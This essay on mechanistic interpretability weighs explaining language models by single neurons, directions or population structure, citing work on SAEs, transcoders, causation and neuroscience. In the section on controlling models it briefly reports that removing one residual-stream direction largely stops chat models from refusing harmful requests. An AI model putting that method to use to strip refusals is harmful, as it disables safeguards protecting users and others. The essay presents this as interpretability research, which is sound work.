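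Random models are a useful control for the same reason. If a map fits an untrained network as well as a trained one, its fit isn't evidence of what training produced. However, this control wouldn't expose the error with the carried 1, because the directions behind it may exist only in trained models. Finding that error required an ablation and examining the geometry.

### What does non-uniqueness cost?

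If different neurons can do the same job, researchers can't claim to have found *the* mechanism. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, don't think this is a great loss. A biologist can explain a heart by its chambers, its cells or its molecules, and none of these is the only correct level. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and intervene on the network. This is persuasive for explanations at different levels, such as one that describes pizza networks and one that describes the template they share with clocks. It doesn't justify accepting two rival explanations at the same level when a further swap could decide between them, as it did for u and w.

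Choosing the wrong explanation may or may not lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. The three orders of addition give the same result on every input, so someone who picks the wrong one will still correctly predict what an undisturbed network does. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. Explanations that researchers have checked on only a limited set of inputs are riskier because they may fail on others. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes. They cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly stable while the components carrying it out changed. An explanation based on that algorithm is more likely to apply to another model than a list of neurons is.

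The problem for control is different and depends on the goal. Producing a behaviour takes only one effective intervention, which doesn't have to involve the mechanism the model normally uses. The false "carried 1" in Llama, for example, reliably changes sums. Preventing a behaviour is harder, because anyone who disables one mechanism has to know whether another can take its place. Removing those two dimensions left Llama's arithmetic almost untouched, so an engineer who relied on the swap experiments and deleted them to stop the model from carrying would have had little effect.

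## Should networks be explained by neurons, directions or populations?

One argument would rule out explanations by single neurons from the start:

1. A network's behaviour survives changes to its individual neurons.
2. A good explanation of a behaviour cites what makes a difference to it.
3. So a good explanation of a network's behaviour doesn't cite individual neurons.

The first step is true of most neurons in a large model, but not all. The place classifier needed its bed unit to recognise youth hostels, and Llama-7B produced gibberish without its super weight. If behaviour survives changes to most neurons but not all, it follows only that most neurons don't belong in the explanation of a given answer, which few researchers would dispute.

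A network's computation might depend on several neurons together even if no single neuron makes a difference, and an explanation that cites several neurons still cites neurons. A wall stays up without any one brick, but it would be odd to explain how it stands without mentioning bricks. If we rejected explanations by neurons because the network can work without any one of them, we would have a similar reason to reject explanations by directions, since GPT-2 could usually still choose the right name without the five directions most selective for particular names.

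The second step sounds like common sense, but it has a well-known exception.

### Causes that a network can do without

Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Removing just one fire would not have saved the house, so if a cause always had to make a difference by itself, neither fire would have caused the loss.

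The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test in 1985. Something is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that together are enough for the result. The first fire counts as a cause because it and the dry timber are together enough to destroy the house, and the timber alone is not.

To run this test on a neuron, we first have to remove its possible stand-ins. Shilov and colleagues did so with the six neurons that make Llama follow "an" with a vowel. When they kept only the neuron in layer 14, the KL divergence was 0.68, well above their limit of 0.2 for a sufficient group. Adding the neuron in layer 5 reduced it to 0.07. The neuron in layer 5 is therefore a necessary part of a sufficient pair, although removing it from the full group of six changes almost nothing. ("Sufficient" here takes for granted the attention layers and all the other MLP layers, which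 the researchers left in place.)

This test separates redundant neurons from idle ones, because a neuron that always outputs zero could never pass it. But too many neurons can pass it. In the earlier example, 1,000 neurons each add 0.01 to the score for "cat". If "dog" scores 4, any 401 of them are enough for "cat" to win, and each of the 1,000 is a necessary part of some such set. All 1,000 therefore count as causes, and listing them would be a correct but nearly useless explanation.

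### How much detail should a cause include?

In *Mental Causation* (1992), the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that pecks only at red things. Suppose it pecks at a scarlet triangle. The explanation "because it was scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, and "because it was coloured" is too general, since it would have ignored a blue one. "Because it was red" is proportional to the effect. James Woodward uses a similar idea in his theory of causal explanation, in which explaining something means showing how it would have been different if its causes had been different.

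For the 1,000 neurons, the proportional cause of the answer "cat" is that their total activation is above 4. The exact activation of each neuron is too specific, like the exact shade of red, because many other combinations would have given the same answer. A direction explains the answer well here, since the total is a weighted sum of their activations.

A single neuron can also be the proportionate explanation. When Llama copies the name "Delta" from earlier in a text, one neuron in layer 23 makes a very large difference, at least when most other neurons in the four layers tested are disabled. Citing all of the more than 57,000 neurons in those layers would be too broad, like saying that the pigeon pecked because the triangle was coloured.

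The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall objected in 2016 that proportionality doesn't favour coarse causes. A chart of the pigeon's response to every shade also lets us predict correctly what would happen if the colour changed. Similarly, a full list of activations and weights lets us predict everything we could predict from the total, as well as the effect of zeroing neuron 7. The shorter explanation is better only if we have no use for the detail it leaves out.

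### This network or every network?

Which details are useful depends on the question. An explanation of why a particular copy of Llama wrote "essential" after "play an" can name neurons. Language models in general follow "an" with words that start with a vowel sound because English text does so and training rewards models for predicting it. This general explanation doesn't mention neurons, but it wouldn't help an engineer find a fault in one model.

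Multiple realization, the possibility of different mechanisms doing the same job, counts against a general law about neuron 11,888 in layer 14, but not against citing that neuron to explain what one model did. Similarly, cars shouldn't be defined by their fuel pumps, since electric cars have none, but a mechanic can still blame the pump when a particular car won't start.

Representational drift can also make single-neuron explanations of a brain outdated within weeks. A language model with fixed weights doesn't drift, so there is more reason to look beyond single neurons in brains than in language models.

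### The case for populations

David Barack and John Krakauer (2021) distinguish two views of how brains produce thought. The Sherringtonian view, named after the reflex researcher Charles Sherrington, explains thought by the signals that particular neurons receive, transform and pass on through particular connections. The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, who modelled memory as a pattern that a whole network settles into. It explains thought by spaces of possible population activity, and by movement within those spaces or transformations between them.

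The two views explain differently how a monkey judges which way a cloud of flickering dots is drifting. In the Sherringtonian account, neurons in one visual area detect motion and send signals to another area, where activity builds up until the monkey moves its eyes. In a Hopfieldian account, the activity of many neurons is a point in a space with one axis for the monkey's choice and another for the strength of the motion. The decision is a path through this space, and stronger motion moves the point further along the second axis.

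Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view, but they keep particular neurons as secondary explainers. In their account, the neurons' identity and connections explain how the brain produces the space. Similarly, if a ball breaks a window, we first cite the ball's speed and hardness, and mention its molecules only if someone asks why it was hard.

Their argument doesn't depend on robustness. They argue that thought needs representations that can occur without the thing they represent, as when someone plans a flight with no aeroplane in sight, and that can combine in systematic ways. They argue that the Sherringtonian view can't explain this, though it may work for simple links between sensation and movement. Choosing between "is" and "are" seems closer to these simple links, so their argument gives us little reason to avoid explaining that choice by neurons.

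R. Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden (2021) defend a related position in *The population doctrine in cognitive neuroscience*. They treat the population as the basic unit of computation, and study which directions carry information, which region of the space activity occupies and how activity moves through it over time. This approach can be necessary, as with the monkey that prepares a reach without moving its arm, because only the combined activity of its motor neurons shows why the muscles stay still.

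Recent recordings also suggest that most neurons don't have a single function. Technology Networks' *The Majority of Neurons May Not Have One Job* reports on a study of 43 regions of the mouse cortex, in which all the mice did the same type of task. Neurons in the primary sensory areas were fairly specialised, but most others responded in very diverse ways.

Such variety can be useful. Suppose neuron a responds to a touch and neuron b to a sound, and a later neuron should fire if exactly one of the two occurs. No weighted sum of a and b with a simple threshold can do this. But if a third neuron, c, fires only when the touch and the sound occur together, then a + b − 2c is 1 for either one alone and 0 for both or neither. Neuron c stands for neither touch nor sound, and its use is clear only when we look at all three neurons. However, the mouse study measured what neurons respond to, not what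 happens without them, so a neuron with many responses might still be important for only one of them.

Populations in language models also have structure that no single direction can capture. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes days of the week and months of the year as loops in a model's activations, and years as smooth curves. A loop needs at least two dimensions. On a clock face, for example, 12 and 6 have the same horizontal position, so you can't tell them apart from that position alone.

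The curve still has to come from neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines how Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, tracks its position in a line of text. Of eight learned features that each respond most at a particular position, seven each closely followed the activity of a single neuron. The two descriptions are compatible. The curve shows how positions in the line relate to one another, and an experimenter can use the neurons to identify which parts to alter.

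### The case for directions

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in image models that respond to both poetry and dice. If a neuron has no single meaning, naming it explains little. The superposition hypothesis offers a reason: a layer may have to represent more features than it has neurons, so it gives each feature its own direction. (A feature here is anything that the network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic".)

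Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs three features. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1 adds (1, 0) to the activations
- feature 2 adds (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3 adds (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activations extend along that feature's direction and turning negative results into zero. If only feature 1 is present, the three measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the later layer gets 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together. The first neuron is hard to interpret because it responds to all three features, but each direction represents just one.

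Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. Suppose two neurons represent only two features, along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't outnumber the neurons. The same essay lists this possibility and two others, that the network stores features nonlinearly or that it combines information without separate features.

If superposition is right, we need a way to find the directions. One way is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rebuild a layer's activations accurately while using few directions at a time. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried this in 2023 on a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. A human rater scored neurons and the directions the SAE found, called features, out of 14 for how well an explanation fitted them. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature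 scored 12.

This result helped persuade many researchers to study SAE features instead of neurons. But the model had only 512 neurons to represent a whole language, so superposition was probably much stronger in that model than in one with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Later work has also made SAE features look less like natural parts of the model. Researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that the usual overall scores often don't show whether features reflect learned computation. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs started from different random weights learn mostly different features.

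Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Many interpretability researchers use them as a readable substitute for the layer. A transcoder's features can point in any direction, but in 13 transcoders for models from three families, each feature in a distinct group had nearly the same input and output weights as a single neuron. These "neuron features" typically made up around half of all feature activity in the later layers, but were much less common in early layers.

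Other features did separate things that neurons mix. When Gemma was translating the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer, and none of them meant "red". The transcoder combined groups of two to four neurons into features that did. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this preliminary evidence, and they aren't sure that the model itself uses such features.

### The case for neurons

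The strongest evidence for explaining networks by neurons comes from a direct comparison with SAE features. Arora and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "The athlete that the managers…" and measured how far it scored the correct verb form above the incorrect one. They used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of sentences per pattern to choose the most important neurons or SAE features and 40 other pairs to test the choice.

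A good circuit has to pass two tests. For faithfulness, the researchers kept only the circuit and set everything else of the same kind to its average activation. For completeness, they did the reverse and averaged only the circuit. In both cases, they expressed what remained of the model's preference as

(margin that remains − margin with everything averaged) / (normal margin − margin with everything averaged).

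Suppose the right verb normally leads by 5 points, and by 1 point when everything is averaged. If it leads by 4.6 points with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If it leads by 1.2 points without the circuit, completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

About 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both. When the researchers used an older method for estimating each part's importance to choose neurons and SAE features, they needed somewhat more neurons than features, but a newer method called RelP closed the gap. Some earlier comparisons may therefore have made neurons look worse than they are. However, verb agreement in four fixed patterns is an easy task, and 200 neurons are too many for a person to understand at a glance.

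Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state, as we would expect if it first works out the state and then the capital. Because the researchers chose the 23 by hand, this is evidence that some neurons have understandable roles, not that all 257 do.

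Nick Cammarata of Goodfire makes a much broader claim in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He argues that most neurons have one central meaning that researchers had overlooked. One neuron in an image model became famous for responding to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata says it detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

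thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the essay's main figures. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, 7% had two related jobs and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, since positive and negative values can mean different things.) Cammarata thinks that most neurons that still look polysemantic began with one meaning and grew related offshoots during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

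If this is right, the meanings aren't arbitrary, but they may still be hard to predict. For example, someone who knew only that a neuron detects "iy" wouldn't expect it to respond to "do it yourself". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic.

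Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. Coverage has misleadingly compared this with the 1.7% of the model's neurons that his 2023 project could interpret. The older figure counts the 5,203 neurons, out of about 307,000, for which a short explanation written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variation in activity. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test if the explanation is poor or if much of the neuron's activity is weak and unrelated to the meaning.

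Tigges and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, add evidence in *Neurons as an interpretable basis*. Shilov and colleagues credit them with finding short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model that predict when those neurons will be strongly active. Goodfire has a commercial interest in these findings because it offers to interpret other companies' models. The 90% figure depends on Goodfire's work alone. The general case for neurons has wider support, since Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford reached similar conclusions, as did Shabalin and Piotrowski at Anthropic.

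Another approach is to train models whose neurons are easier to understand. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They could trace small circuits for simple tasks, but the models were less capable than ordinary ones of the same size, and the method was hard to scale. These models show that a network can work with interpretable neurons, though ordinary networks may not have them.

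Whittington and Dorrell's argument about energy use gives neuroscientists a different reason to record from single neurons. Suppose one pair of neurons represents two variables as x and y, and another pair represents them as (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. The second pair's activity is a rotation of the first's, so the distances between population states are the same in both. A researcher who compares only those distances can't tell the pairs apart, but one who looks at single neurons can. If saving energy pushes each neuron towards representing one variable, a neuron's responses are a clue to which variables the brain uses.

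### Predicting what a unit will do

Explanations of neurons, directions and populations should all pass the same tests, such as helping us predict activity on new inputs. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) ran this test on a weight-sparse model with 4,096 candidate neurons. A language model guessed what a neuron responds to and wrote new prompts that should or shouldn't activate it. Its predictions were right 75% of the time on average and better than chance for 12 of 14 neurons, which is a modest success given that the model being explained was designed to be readable.

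In ordinary models, the result depends on how much of a neuron's activity we try to explain. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features. When they included weaker activations, neurons were noticeably harder to interpret.

Directions are clearly better than neurons at picking out rare, specific things. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the text that activated each most strongly contained the phrase. The feature's text did in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron's in almost none. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons rose to 20.1%.

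A readout fitted to the whole population can predict at least as well as any one neuron in it, because it can use that neuron alone. On 113 classification tasks, SAE features didn't outperform logistic regression, which can give every coordinate its own weight. But a population readout may rely on information that the network never uses, so accurate prediction isn't enough for an explanation.

Nanda raises a further problem for explanations built from single units. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers can understand part of what a neuron does without ever being sure they understand all of it. For example, a neuron that detects pointed objects might have a quite different role when another neuron is also active. This problem applies just as much to SAE features.

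### Controlling the model

Changing a single neuron can precisely control a model's answer. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activation of one "say a capital" neuron by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions like the one about Dallas. On most of these questions, they could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

Most neurons aren't like this. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed the activation of each of a chat model's 442,368 MLP neurons up once and down once while asking "Who are you?" In just under 4% of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Like stimulating a few neurons in a mouse, this shows what a neuron can do when its activation is forced, but not what it normally does.

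Directions have the better record of explaining broad behaviours. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that chat models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed one direction from the residual stream. They identified the direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, without an SAE. Arora and colleagues note that methods that use labelled examples in this way often outperform SAEs. But researchers who use these methods have to know in advance which behaviour they are looking for.

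### Faithfulness to the original model

Neurons start with an advantage because they are already part of the model, while an SAE or transcoder only approximates it. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced an MLP layer with either a transcoder or the layer's most active neurons. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output more accurately, but the neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of the transcoder's accuracy apparently made no difference to the rest of the model.

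This was true only after the researchers trained an additional linear map to correct the selected neurons' output. Without that map, the neurons did worse on both measures. A layer's weakly active neurons therefore also matter, at least collectively, and a list of the top 50 doesn't fully explain what the layer does.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, and all its other features together scored only about 0.05. Most of the transcoder's agreement with the layer therefore came from features that copy neurons. They didn't test larger changes, which might give a different result.

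Population summaries can also be unfaithful because researchers often keep only the largest patterns of activity. Such a summary of Hawes and Nolan's networks could omit a small pattern that the networks depend on.

### Would the same units come back?

If a unit is a real part of a network and not a product of the method, researchers should find it again when they repeat the analysis. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma, changing only the random starting weights. They counted the features in one transcoder that had a close match in the other:

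| Features in each transcoder | Features with a match | Share of all features | Share of matched features that copy a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | about 30% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | about 20% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | about 13% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | about 8% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | about 2% | 48% |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger little more than doubled the number of stable features. Even the largest transcoder found only about as many stable features as the layer has neurons, which is 10,240, or 20,480 if we count positive and negative activations separately. In these transcoders, features that didn't copy a neuron tended to stay closer to their random starting weights than features that did. In another type of transcoder, most of the active features moved far from their starting weights.

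Neurons pass this test easily because they don't depend on a second network, but they do much worse if we retrain the language model itself. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five models that differed only in their random starting point. Only 1% to 5% of the neurons had counterparts that were active on the same inputs in the other models, so most of a catalogue of one model's neurons would not apply to another model.

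Population structure seems to survive retraining better, as the circles in networks that learn modular addition suggest. But networks with the same circles can use different methods, so comparing only the circles wouldn't distinguish a clock network from a pizza network.
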